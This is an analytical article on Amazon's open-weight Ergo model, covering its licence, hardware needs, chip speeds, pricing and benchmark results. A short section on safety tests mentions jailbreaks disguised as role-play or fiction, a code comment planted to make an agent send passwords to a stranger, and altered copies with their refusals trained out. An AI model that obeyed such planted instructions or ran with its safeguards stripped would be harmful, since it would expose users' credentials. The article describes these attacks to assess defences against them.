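Amazon put its main commercial restriction on hosting. A company that sells others access to Ergo over the internet needs a separate agreement with Amazon once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Cornelißen explains that this figure includes all revenue across the whole corporate group, so a large company that earns a few thousand dollars from hosting Ergo would still need an agreement. The rule applies only to companies that offer the model itself as a service, so a software maker that uses Ergo to power a support chat in its own product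 doesn't need this agreement, whatever its revenue.

Microsoft and Google are far over the limit, as is nearly any established hosting company. They cannot offer Ergo to their cloud customers unless Amazon agrees, and Amazon can presumably charge for that. A customer could still rent plain servers from Google and run Ergo for its own use, because it would not be selling access. Small hosts need no agreement. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page that tracks model prices, listed nine providers on 3 December, including Bedrock, and one of them charged slightly less than Amazon did. The list does not show which of the others needed an agreement.

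The clause supports Fried's explanation that Amazon can give the model away and earn money by running it. It restricts the companies best able to spread Ergo, which Amazon would have no reason to do if it only wanted as many people as possible to use the model. Meta's Llama licences have a similar clause, which required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, whatever they used the model for. Only a handful of firms are that large. Amazon's limit is low enough to apply to hundreds of companies, but only if they sell access to the model.

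Cornelißen also notes that the licence has no rule about using Ergo's output to train other models, whereas sellers of closed models commonly forbid customers to use output to build competing models. The licence does ban any attempt to use Ergo to reconstruct its training data, which Amazon has not published.

### Acceptable use and termination

An acceptable use policy in the same file applies to everyone, including companies that run Ergo on their own machines. Many of its prohibitions are standard, such as those on fraud and cyberattacks. Cornelißen singles out some rules that matter more to ordinary businesses. For decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law, Amazon requires human oversight, testing and a notice to the people who use the system. A law firm can have Ergo check contracts, as Amazon suggests, but it can't leave the decision to the model. Amazon also states that it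 did not design or test Ergo for uses that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants, so a company that builds such a system does so at its own risk. Ergo is also not meant for people under 18, which is further evidence that Amazon did not intend it as a mass-market chatbot.

Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence used for many models, has none of these conditions. Anyone may use the material for any purpose, and a rival cloud company of any size may sell access to it. The main requirements are that users keep the licence and copyright notices and mark the files they have changed. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not accept licences that exclude particular groups or kinds of use. Ergo's licence does both, since it treats large hosts differently and forbids some applications. The difference is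 small in practice for a bank that wants a coding agent for its own staff, but it matters much more to a cloud company or a start-up that hopes to become one.

Termination could matter to the bank too. Cornelißen does not describe how the licence can end, and a company that plans to depend on Ergo for years should look for that clause first. A customer can keep the downloaded file, but its right to use the file comes from the licence. If Amazon can end that right after a breach, for instance of the acceptable use policy, a customer that breaks the terms could lose the right to use the model. Cornelißen does report that the licence does not specify which country's law applies or which courts would hear a dispute. European customers make their contract with an Amazon company in Luxembourg.

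### Safety tests

According to the launch post in TechPowerUp, Amazon tested Ergo before release for harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy. In each area, it checked whether the model refused what it should and still helped with legitimate requests. The testers disguised some harmful requests as role-play or fiction, or claimed authority they did not have. Amazon reports that Ergo "consistently declines" such requests. The testers also ran Ergo as an agent in isolated environments to check whether it asked before taking a dangerous action and proceeded when a request was safe. For privacy, they checked whether it avoided giving out people's private information.

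These are sensible tests for a coding agent, which can delete files or expose passwords by mistake. But Amazon describes the outcomes without refusal rates or case counts, so a customer can't tell whether "consistently" means 95% of the time or 99.9%, which is a large difference for an agent that runs thousands of commands a day. The post is vaguer still about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as a code comment with an instruction to send passwords to a stranger. Amazon wrote that it had trained Ergo to resist them but gave no results.

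The tests also apply only to the model as Amazon released it. Anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and Cornelißen reports that altered versions were already circulating on Hugging Face by 2 December. Using one breaches the licence, which forbids deliberately disabling the model's safeguards, but Amazon has no obvious way to detect this on a private machine. Amazon can learn little from a refusal test about how much harm an altered copy could do. It would have to measure what the model can do for an attacker when it does not refuse, and none of the three areas it describes covers this.

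AWS's rule that self-hosting companies must provide their own safeguards is reasonable, because Amazon cannot monitor a model on someone else's computers. These companies therefore need people who can test an agent, limit which commands it may run and watch for planted instructions. A large bank probably employs such people already, but a small firm that wants to avoid sending its code to an outside provider may be unable to do this work.

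### What self-hosting takes

Hardware is a bigger obstacle for most companies. AI servers commonly hold eight accelerators, the chips that run the model, and the whole model has to fit in their combined memory with some left over. TrustList gives the sizes of Ergo's three versions, and the smallest barely fits in an older server.

| Version | Bits per weight | File size | Eight 80 GB accelerators (640 GB) | Eight Nvidia B200s (about 1.4 TB) |
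|---|---|---|---|---|
| MXFP4 | mostly 4 | 626 GB | Fits, with 14 GB left | Fits |
| MXFP8 | mostly 8 | 1.17 TB | Too large | Fits |
| BF16 | 16 | 2.22 TB | Too large | Too large |

The eight accelerators have about 60 GB of memory left in total. The margin appears to be only 14 GB, or less than 2 GB each, if memory and file sizes are compared directly, but a gigabyte of memory is about 7% larger than a gigabyte of file size. The software that runs the model takes up a good part of the remaining space, and the rest has to hold the context, which is the numbers stored for each earlier token the model may use.

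The context quickly fills the space. For a rough estimate, suppose a model with Ergo's pattern of attention has 60 layers and, as is common, each layer stores about 4 kilobytes per token. Fifteen of the layers would attend to the whole context, and with a million tokens they would need about 64 GB. Even one job of the maximum length would not fit, let alone several engineers' jobs at once. A company could limit the context to a fraction of its full length, but it would lose one of the features that suit Ergo to long agent work. Even some commercial hosts limit it. Featherless, for example, offers only 262,000 tokens, according to the price tracker.

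The official guide for SGLang, a program for running models on servers, therefore sets a higher minimum, which Cornelißen cites as eight B200s or four of Nvidia's newer GB300s. Four GB300s have about 1.1 TB of memory in total, which leaves roughly 500 GB for the context and everything else. Both are current data-centre chips, and few companies outside the technology industry own any.

Ergo does not strictly need a data centre. The Homelab Bench's *Amazon's 1.1T AI Model Runs on 8x NVIDIA GB10 Cluster (2025)* (2026), a hobbyist blog post, describes it running on eight small desktop machines with 128 GB of memory each. The post credits Amazon with the demonstration but links to a report by the hardware site ServeTheHome, so its details need some caution. It also gives no speed. The model would fit, since the machines have about 1 TB of memory together. But that memory is far slower than a data-centre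 chip's, so a cluster like this would be better suited to one user who can accept slow responses than to a department.

Limited software support was a smaller problem and is probably temporary. Amazon said customers could run Ergo with SGLang or vLLM, the most popular programs for this purpose, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot. A day after the launch, Cornelißen found that only a pre-release version of vLLM supported Ergo, and that llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on personal computers, did not support it.

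Fine-tuning can take far more hardware than running the model. The usual method for training all of a model's weights needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to store the weight along with its corrections and running averages. For 1.11 trillion weights, that is nearly 18 TB, the memory of about 100 B200s. Other methods need less memory because they leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra ones. Most companies that accept Bezos's invitation to fine-tune Ergo will have to use these methods, which can teach the model a company's style and procedures but are less suited to teaching it a large body of new knowledge.

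LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) concludes that Ergo will remain difficult to run on a company's own premises because of its size. Gupta, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, agrees that self-hosting costs more but thinks businesses are accepting the cost to keep their data. Both can be right about different companies. A company that rents a server pays for it even when it is idle, while a Bedrock customer pays only for the tokens it uses. Self-hosting therefore makes sense only for a company with enough work to keep the server busy, or with data so sensitive that it will pay extra.

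Cornelißen reports that customers in AWS regions such as Frankfurt and Zurich can use Ergo on Bedrock only through global routing, which may send their requests to data centres anywhere in the world. AWS says that Bedrock does not store the requests or train on them, but AWS offers no way to keep the processing inside the EU. A hospital group or public agency that must keep certain data in the EU therefore cannot process it with Ergo on Bedrock. It could instead run the weights on European servers, if it can afford them.

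The companies that can run the downloaded model themselves are therefore mostly large ones, such as banks, telecoms companies and defence contractors, along with technology firms that already own or rent modern AI servers. Many of them could already run a Chinese open-weight model, and Cornelißen sees no compelling reason for a company that runs Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek to switch. Ergo is most useful to a company that has the servers and staff but whose lawyers or customers will not accept a Chinese model. Smaller businesses can download the same files, but nearly all will pay Amazon or another host to run the model.

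## Speed and price on Amazon's chips

When Amazon hosts Ergo, it charges customers $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. Amazon says the model generates more than 400 tokens a second on its Trainium3 chips and up to 2,200 on a newer system, Trainium3SR. Both speeds depend mainly on how fast the chips can read the model's weights from memory.

### Why memory limits the speed

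A model processes the prompt in a stage called prefill, then writes the answer in a stage called decode. Prefill makes good use of a chip because the model has the whole prompt and can apply each weight to thousands of tokens at once. Decode is slower because each new token depends on the one before it. For every token, the chip reads the active weights again and does only a little arithmetic with each. Amazon described decode in March 2026 as "inherently serial, computationally light, and memory bandwidth intensive". Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from its memory in a second.

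Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token. At four bits each, or half a byte, they take up 27.5 GB. If the chips serve one customer and read those weights once per token, they need this much bandwidth:

- 400 tokens a second × 27.5 GB = 11 TB a second
- 2,200 tokens a second × 27.5 GB = 60.5 TB a second

AWS lists Trainium3 with 144 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which it can read at 4.9 TB a second. At that rate, one chip could run Ergo at no more than 178 tokens a second. Amazon needs at least three chips to reach 400 tokens a second, and at least five to hold the 626 GB file. Computing speed is much less of a constraint. At 400 tokens a second, Ergo does about 44 trillion operations a second, less than 2% of the 2.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second that one Trainium3 can do.

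These bandwidth figures are rough because they assume that the chips read at their full rated speed and that Amazon stores all the active weights in four bits. The sizes of the published files suggest that Amazon left the 21 billion parameters shared by every token at 16 bits. If Bedrock does the same, the chips must read about 60 GB per token, and both bandwidth figures more than double. The chips must also read the numbers stored for earlier tokens. This adds little to a short job, but with a full million-token context it could add about another 60 GB per token.

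Other techniques, such as speculative decoding, reduce the memory bandwidth needed. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first wrong one, so text quality doesn't suffer. If each pass yields three tokens on average, generating 400 tokens a second takes only about 3.7 TB a second, and generating 2,200 takes about 20 TB a second. The actual reduction is smaller for a mixture of experts, since the guessed tokens may need different experts. Speculative decoding works well for code because much of it is predictable.

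A cloud company also serves many customers at once, which affects the price more than the speed. Suppose 256 customers each need their next token at the same moment. Together they will use nearly all of Ergo's experts, so the chips have to read the entire model, about 550 GB. That is 2.1 GB per customer, a thirteenth of what one customer alone would need. Generating 400 tokens a second for every customer requires reading 220 TB a second. A full Trainium3 server has 706 TB a second of memory bandwidth, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). Larger groups make each token cheaper but each step slower, so a host has to trade speed against cost.

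### Trainium3SR and Turbo mode

HBM sits next to the processor, and data takes time to cross between them. Static random-access memory (SRAM) sits on the processor chip itself and is much faster, but an ordinary Trainium3 chip has far too little of it to hold Ergo. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* gives 32 MB for each core, and AWS says the chip has eight cores, which makes 256 MB. Ergo's weights would fill the SRAM of about 2,400 such chips.

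Amazon therefore designed a new chip around SRAM and paired it with Trainium3 (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). Trainium3 does the prefill and the new chip does the decode. But SRAM takes up much more silicon than HBM for the same amount of data, so Amazon probably has to spread a model of Ergo's size over many of the new chips.

On paper, 13 ordinary Trainium3 chips also have the 60.5 TB a second of memory bandwidth needed for 2,200 tokens a second. But chips that share a model must exchange results in every layer, and at that speed each token gets only 0.45 milliseconds. If Ergo has 60 layers, each layer has less than 8 microseconds for all its reading, arithmetic and communication, so even tiny delays add up. This may be why Amazon developed the chips and the network as one system. Dolejš reports in *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* that the system consists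 of two chips, one high-speed network and one set of developer tools, and that this lets Amazon optimise inference in ways that separate components would not allow.

Amazon had first planned to use another company's chips for decode. In March 2026 it announced that Bedrock would run prefill on Trainium and decode on the CS-3, a system from the chip maker Cerebras. It also planned to run leading open-source models and its own Nova models on Cerebras hardware later in the year. Less than nine months later, Amazon had its own decode chip and demonstrated it with Ergo.

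Customers reach Trainium3SR through Ergo's Turbo mode, which is still in limited preview. EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System* (2026) reports that Amazon will announce the price later. Turbo mode could well cost more than the standard price, since it uses additional chips and Amazon has few of them at first. Until the price is out, customers can't assume that $3 will get them 2,200 tokens a second.

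Other models may soon match Ergo's speed. DeSantis said in his keynote that Amazon would add capacity in the new year and optimise other models for Trainium3SR, "whether those built by Amazon or by our partners", as Millward quotes him. He did not name any models. If Claude is among them, customers will get a stronger model at a similar speed, and Ergo will have to compete more on price.

### Who has measured these speeds

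The 400 and the 2,200 are both Amazon's figures, and the 2,200 is a peak. Amazon also says that models of similar ability usually run at less than half of Ergo's standard speed. On 3 December, *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* still had no measured speed for Bedrock. It had recorded uptime of 97.8% for Bedrock and 99.5% for another host, Io Net, but two days is too short to judge either.

Outsiders have tested the standard Trainium3 chip. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed real coding-agent sessions on a Trainium3 server and compared its output with the total cost of owning the hardware. At every speed they tested, Trainium3 produced more output per dollar than any other chip except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin. It did less well on how long users wait for the first token. The researchers work for SemiAnalysis, as do Xie and colleagues, and they thank AWS engineers for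 explaining the chip and helping to validate the experiments. They published the test four days before Ergo came out, so it isn't direct evidence about Ergo.

It does make Amazon's 400 tokens a second easier to believe. Chen and colleagues also found that Trainium3 can reach its full memory bandwidth while moving data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs cannot do. The calculation above assumed full bandwidth, which chips often fall well short of in practice. The only comparison so far for Trainium3SR comes from Amazon. According to 智东西's conference report, *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), Amazon showed tests on several models in which its system was the fastest.

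### Why speed matters more for agents

A chat reply of 500 tokens takes 1.25 seconds at 400 tokens a second and about a quarter of a second at 2,200. Hardly anyone would notice the difference, because reading the reply takes over a minute. But nobody reads along while an agent works, and it may write 100,000 tokens to finish a job. That takes more than eight minutes at 200 tokens a second, just over four at 400 and 45 seconds at 2,200. A programmer will probably stay with the problem during a 45-second wait but will start on something else if the wait is eight minutes.

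The agent also spends time on work that a faster model can't shorten, such as running tests or installing software. If this takes five minutes in the same job, the total falls from just over nine minutes at 400 tokens a second to just under six at 2,200. The job finishes only 1.6 times as fast, even though the model writes 5.5 times as fast. Amazon is aware of this limit, and Matt Wood advised people at the conference to "think about tasks, not tokens". 智东西 describes a design in which Trainium3 reads the prompt, Trainium3SR writes the output and Graviton5, Amazon's general-purpose processor, runs the agent's tools.

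### What a task costs

Wood's advice applies to prices too. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, and the price tracker lists $0.03 per million for cached input, which is text the server has processed recently. An agent normally resends its whole history with every request, and a server that has kept the numbers it computed for that history can skip most of the prefill.

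A coding agent might read 200,000 tokens of new material and write 100,000 tokens in one job. If its context grows steadily to 200,000 tokens over 18 requests, each request resends about 100,000 old tokens on average, or 1.8 million in all. On Bedrock, the new input costs $0.20, the resent tokens, which are cached, cost about $0.05, and the output costs $0.30, for a total of $0.55. Without the discount for cached input, the job would cost $2.30.

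The table compares this with two other hosts of Ergo and with Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model of the previous generation. *Amazon Bedrock Pricing Explained*, a guide by the AWS consultancy Caylent, gives the Opus prices for input and output. The cached price for Opus assumes Anthropic's usual 90% discount.

| Model and host | New input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Cost of the job |
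|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo, Amazon Bedrock | $1.00 | $0.03 | $3.00 | $0.55 |
| Ergo, InferenceNet | $0.90 | $0.027 | $2.70 | $0.50 |
| Ergo, Io Net | $1.00 | $0.08 | $3.00 | $0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon Bedrock | $5.00 | $0.50 (assumed) | $25.00 | $4.40 |

Io Net has the same main prices as Bedrock, but the job costs 16% more there because Io Net charges more for cached input. Buyers of agents should check that price first, although sellers rarely advertise it, and then check how long the host keeps the cache. If half of the cached text had expired before the agent needed it, the job on Bedrock would cost $1.43.

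Opus 4.8 costs eight times as much as Ergo for this job. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5, which is much better at coding, so the table shows roughly how much cheaper Ergo is than large closed models, but not how much a customer would save over the best one today. The gap is smaller for mid-sized closed models. Until the end of August, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 had a launch price of $2 for input and $10 for output. At that price, the job would have cost about $1.76 with the same discount on cached input.

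These totals assume that each model needs the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. One model may find a bug after reading three files, while another reads thirty and rewrites its fix several times. If a model costs half as much per token but uses three times as many tokens, each task costs 50% more. Reasoning models widen these differences because they write long working notes before they act, and customers usually pay for those notes as output.

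Failed attempts also add to the cost. If a model solves half of its tasks and a test reliably exposes the failures, a customer pays for two attempts per solution on average, so a $0.55 job costs $1.10. Ergo would still be far cheaper than Opus 4.8. But if a person has to find the mistake, an engineer who costs $100 an hour uses up the $3.85 difference between the two models in a little over two minutes. A cheap model therefore saves the most on work that software can check, such as making a program pass its tests, and may save nothing on work that a person has to review line by line.

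Gillin quotes DeSantis as telling the audience that Ergo's price was "a fraction of the cost of models of similar capabilities". That may be true of the closed models from a few months earlier. It fits less well with Amazon's launch post, in which an average software task cost only about 10% less on Ergo than on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model closest to it in ability. A customer who switched from Kimi would save time but not much money.

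### Trainium4

Amazon plans to release the next chip, Trainium4, in the second half of 2027. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) lists the targets as ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, five times the memory bandwidth and twice the memory. A year earlier, Amazon had aimed for six times the performance and four times the bandwidth. AWS's specifications show that the tenfold gain applies to calculations with 4-bit numbers and is fivefold with 8-bit numbers.

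For a model like Ergo, memory bandwidth matters most. A chip that reads 24.5 TB a second could read 27.5 GB of active weights about 890 times a second, compared with 178 for Trainium3. Three chips could hold the model instead of five. Amazon may also be able to shrink the weights. Ordinary 4-bit formats round each weight separately, and AWS says some preserve only about three bits' worth of information. Trainium4 will use a method that encodes up to 256 weights together. 智东西 reports that in AWS's tests this raised the effective precision to 98%, from 78% with evenly spaced values. Customers could then get a better model at four bits, or about the same quality at three bits with a quarter less data to read.

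The same method compressed the data stored for earlier tokens to less than a third of its original size, with almost no loss of quality. That would help with long agent jobs, where this data fills up the memory. All these results come from Amazon's own tests of a chip that customers can't use yet.

Agents also helped design Trainium4. They ran hundreds of experiments in parallel on one important circuit, and automatic checks rejected every version that didn't work correctly. In about a week, they made the circuit roughly 30% more energy-efficient. Amazon says this work used to take engineers months. 智东西 calls the improvement one of the main reasons Amazon raised its performance target. The report doesn't specify which model the agents used.

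### What the joint design suggests

Ergo shows some signs of the joint work on models and chips that Jassy had called for. AWS built Trainium3 to handle 4-bit weights in hardware, which AWS says doubles how fast the chip loads them, and Ergo's default files use a 4-bit format. Trainium3 also has circuits for routing tokens to experts. At the conference, AWS said it trains models to speed up code for its chips. It scores each attempt on its running time and shows the model where the time was spent.

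The timing limits how far Amazon could have designed Ergo and its chips together. AWS launched its Trainium3 servers in December 2025, and according to Wood, Amazon began to build its "production line" for models about a month later. The chip team therefore could not have designed Trainium3 around Ergo, although the model team could adapt Ergo to Trainium3. The chip team had more opportunity to design Trainium3SR and Trainium4 around the model. The features that make Ergo cheap to run also help on other hardware, since Nvidia's chips handle 4-bit weights too and Ergo's architecture is mostly conventional.

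Amazon seems to have designed Ergo to be cheap to serve at scale, first of all on its own chips, which is a sensible aim for a company that sells inference. Herrera writes that customers are most sensitive to price in inference and depend less there on Nvidia's CUDA software, which has made it hard for other chip makers to compete in training. Amazon presented the model and the chip system on the same day, so customers could see how the chips ran a model tuned for them. Amazon did not need a partner's permission to tune the model or publish the results.

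A closed model would have shown off the chips almost as well, but open weights help if Amazon wants other companies to buy the chips. Jassy has said that Amazon will start selling Trainium3 outside AWS in 2027, according to Xie and colleagues. Buyers will want to know that a large, useful model runs well on the hardware from the first day, and they can download Ergo to check. No Amazon executive has publicly given this as a reason for releasing the weights.

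Within two days of the launch, InferenceNet was selling access to Ergo for 10% less than Bedrock. This is slight evidence that Ergo can be run cheaply without Amazon's chips, though InferenceNet may be losing money to attract customers, or Amazon may be keeping part of its cost advantage as profit. Either way, customers who care only about the price per token have a reason to choose InferenceNet, so Amazon will have to compete on speed, reliability or the convenience of an existing AWS account.

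## Results of Amazon's own tests

Ergo's low price saves customers money only if the model can finish their work. Amazon's main evidence that it can is a table in the launch post comparing thirteen models on twelve tests. A dagger marks each score Amazon took from a third-party leaderboard. Amazon produced the other scores itself, for competitors' models as well as its own, so those results also show what the company knew about Ergo when it decided how to sell it.

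### FMR-Bench

FMR-Bench is the private test set that Amazon drew from its own businesses. Amazon kept the data for the benchmark's tasks out of Ergo's training so the model couldn't score well by memorizing answers.

The set has three parts. AI SWE measures software engineering by pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt. Ultra Long Horizon uses the same measure for much longer tasks. For Code Quality, a grader marks the code against a rubric, which can catch problems that pass@1 misses, such as code that runs correctly but is hard to change.

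The table gives the scores from Amazon's own runs, with a dash where Amazon used an outside score. Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro are open-weight models. The others are closed models from Anthropic (Fable and Opus) and OpenAI (GPT).

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 55.3 | 40.8 |
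| Ultra Long Horizon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Code Quality | 32.1 | 28.1 | 51.6 | 49.6 | 45.2 | 22.4 | 16.7 |
| DeepSWE | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 60.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.5 | 29.3 | – | – | – | 9.3 | 31.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 46.2 | 63.3 | – | – | 58.3 | 13.1 | 20.8 |
| ProgramBench | 23.5 | 24.1 | – | 68.8 | 54.8 | 10.1 | 21.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
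| FrontierML | 24.5 | – | 53.5 | 57.5 | 42.9 | 6.4 | 16.9 |
| GDPval-AA 1.0 | 86.2 | 89.0 | 84.4 | 90.8 | 87.5 | 83.3 | 86.5 |

Ergo beat every other open-weight model on all three parts of FMR-Bench. On AI SWE, Kimi came second among open-weight models and Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, came third with 51.3. The newest closed models did much better. Amazon's caption describes Ergo as "in the mix with the frontier", which is generous, because Ergo fails about 35 tasks in 100, more than twice as many as Opus 5.5, which fails about 15.

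Ergo's 6.8-point lead over Kimi could be luck if Amazon used too few tasks. If each model tries each task once and the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6.8 points with 100 tasks and 3.4 with 400. With roughly 400 tasks, the lead would therefore be two standard errors, which is unlikely to be luck. Somewhat fewer would be enough because both models faced the same tasks. Ergo also leads Kimi by 7.4 points on Ultra Long Horizon and by 4.0 on Code Quality, and luck is less likely to explain all three leads than just one.

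### The public tests

Other organisations wrote the public tests, and Amazon ran many of them itself. In DeepSWE, an agent changes an existing codebase. Ergo came third with 74.2, behind Kimi and Fable 5.2 but ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Amazon's bar chart for this test shows Ergo second because it leaves out Fable 5.2, which scored one point more than Ergo in the full table.

On FrontierSWE v2, which consists of larger and harder engineering projects, Ergo scored 31.5 and Kimi scored 29.3. Amazon claims first place among open-weight models, but Ergo led the closest competitor, the Chinese model GLM 5.3, by only 1.3 points. GLM's score of 30.2 comes from an outside leaderboard, and because two different organisations ran the tests, the lead is too small to rely on.

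In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the agent works through a command line, as an engineer does when setting up a server or repairing a program that won't build. Ergo scored 46.2 and Kimi 63.3, the widest gap between them on any test that Amazon ran on both. In ProgramBench, the agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the score counts the programs it gets almost entirely right. Ergo (23.5) nearly matched Kimi (24.1). Terminal-Bench Science tests command-line work in scientific computing. Ergo scored 21.3, well below Kimi's score and less than a third of Fable 5.2's.

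Amazon's main summary of these results, that Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding tests, is accurate. The tests are the three parts of FMR-Bench, DeepSWE, FrontierSWE, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and ProgramBench. The other American models are Inkling 2 Small, Meta's Muse Spark Open, Reflection's Beam and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Inkling came closest on every test, and on DeepSWE it was still 6.9 points behind.

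Amazon also says, correctly, that Ergo ranks first or second on every test among the open-weight models it compared. Which of the two it gets depends on who wrote the test. Ergo is first on all three private tests. On the four public tests, it is narrowly first on one and second to Kimi on the other three. The comparison includes only two Chinese models, Kimi and GLM, and none from DeepSeek or Alibaba, so it doesn't show where Ergo ranks among Chinese open-weight models as a whole.

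### Whether Ergo is "close"

According to Millward, DeSantis said in the keynote that Ergo "is not quite as good as the latest-generation closed-weight models", then added, "But it's close". His summary understates Ergo's result on DeepSWE, where it beat two of the three closed-weight models, but it is wrong about long jobs. Fable 5.2 solved 72.6% of the Ultra Long Horizon tasks, while Ergo solved 20.5%. On ProgramBench, Opus 5.5 scored almost three times as much as Ergo.

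A small difference in reliability on each step can produce a gap like this. Suppose a long job has ten equally hard steps, and one bad step ruins the result. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* finishes the job with probability *p*¹⁰. It must get about 97% of the steps right to finish 72.6% of such jobs, and about 85% to finish 20.5%. The two models would look fairly close on a test of single steps. Real agents can fix earlier mistakes, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it explains how DeSantis could be nearly right about short tasks and badly wrong about long ones.

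Research on other models fits this pattern. *Multi-step SWE* (Lin, 2026) gave nine leading models 69 chains of 5 to 15 engineering requests, each starting from the code the agent had already written. The best model solved 18.5% of the chains, and 38 chains were not solved by any model. The type of work also matters. Mercor (2026) had models build whole products from an empty folder and concluded that good scores on tests with existing code may overstate how reliably models can build from scratch. An existing program already handles details such as time zones and error messages, which an agent editing it can copy. This may partly explain why Ergo scored 74.2 on DeepSWE and only 23.5 on ProgramBench, although the two tests also count success differently.

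DeSantis also told the audience that Ergo was "ahead of the best models from just a few months ago". Amazon's table supports him if he meant GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which Amazon labels the previous generation. Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on all ten tests in the table above and Opus 4.8 on nine, though it led Opus by only 0.3 points on FrontierSWE. But the claim is false if "a few months" means three. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra second on a leaderboard dated September 2026. Amazon ran nine of the ten tests on that model, and Ergo beat it only on DeepSWE.

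In June, DeSantis hoped to close the gap with the leading models within a year, according to *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Six months into that year, by its own measurements, Amazon has nearly closed the gap for changes to existing code but is still far behind on long, independent projects.

### Professional work

Amazon also recommends Ergo for office work. Of Amazon's own tests, only GDPval-AA covers this area, with professional work such as reports and spreadsheets. Ergo scored 86.2, sixth among the eight open-weight models. Two American models scored higher, Inkling 2 Small with 88.4 and Muse Spark Open with 86.3. Amazon claimed first place among American models only for coding, and the claim would have been false on this test.

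Ergo placed sixth of thirteen models on GDPval-AA, but it was only 2.8 points behind Kimi, the highest-scoring open-weight model, and it beat Fable 5.2, which is far stronger on most of the other tests. Scores ranged from 78.7 to 90.8. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 78.7 on GDPval-AA but 4.1 on AI SWE, so GDPval-AA apparently doesn't distinguish well between strong and weak agents.

The result still matters to a company that wants a model for office work. Muse Spark Open did just as well as Ergo on GDPval-AA, though it solved fewer than half as many AI SWE tasks. If a legal department's work resembles GDPval-AA, Ergo's strength in coding is of little use there, and the department can choose a model by price, speed or licence. But Ergo ranks higher among the open-weight models on two outside tests of professional work, AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA.

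### Time and cost per task

In Amazon's tests on AI SWE, Ergo averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, and Kimi averaged 21.7 minutes and $1.58. Amazon describes this as "50% faster" at about 10% lower cost.

Ergo completes 4.2 tasks an hour and Kimi 2.8. That is 52% more for Ergo, so the 50% figure is correct as a rate of work. Ergo takes 7.4 minutes less per task than Kimi's 21.7, a saving of 34%, though many readers will take "50% faster" to mean half the time. Herrera also relays Amazon's claim that Ergo is twice as fast as comparable models. That claim fits the speed at which the model writes tokens, but it doesn't mean that customers' jobs will finish in half the time.

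The two claims are compatible if the agents spend much of their time on something other than writing. If Kimi writes at exactly half Ergo's speed and both models write the same number of tokens, Kimi's extra 7.4 minutes would equal the time Ergo spends writing. Ergo's remaining 6.9 minutes would go to running tests, reading files and other work that takes equally long with either model. On the same assumptions, Turbo mode would cut Ergo's average task from 14.3 minutes to a little over 8 if it writes 5.5 times as fast, as Amazon promises.

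Ergo's advantage is larger per solved task, because it also solves more tasks than Kimi. Dividing average cost and running time by the success rate gives $2.16 and 22 minutes per solved task for Ergo, and $2.70 and 37 minutes for Kimi. Ergo is thus 20% cheaper and takes 41% less time. Amazon didn't advertise these figures, which apply only to AI SWE. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Kimi's much higher success rate could easily cancel out Ergo's lower cost per attempt.

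Amazon made no such comparison with closed models, although many companies will be choosing between Ergo and Claude. Ergo fails 34.6% of AI SWE tasks and Opus 5.5 fails 14.7%, so a customer who switches to Ergo gets about 20 more failures per 100 tasks. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on each failure, the extra failures cost about $10 per task on average. By this rough estimate, Opus 5.5 could cost up to about $11 per task and still be the better buy. The extra cost is much smaller where software can check the work. Engineers who made this calculation would choose between Ergo and Claude much as Diamant described.

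### What a seller's private test can show

Amazon has a good reason to keep its tasks private. Models train on text from the internet, where the tasks and solutions of public tests often end up. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, in 2024 but stopped using it because of flawed tests and leaks into training data (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but five months later it estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken too (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, 2026).

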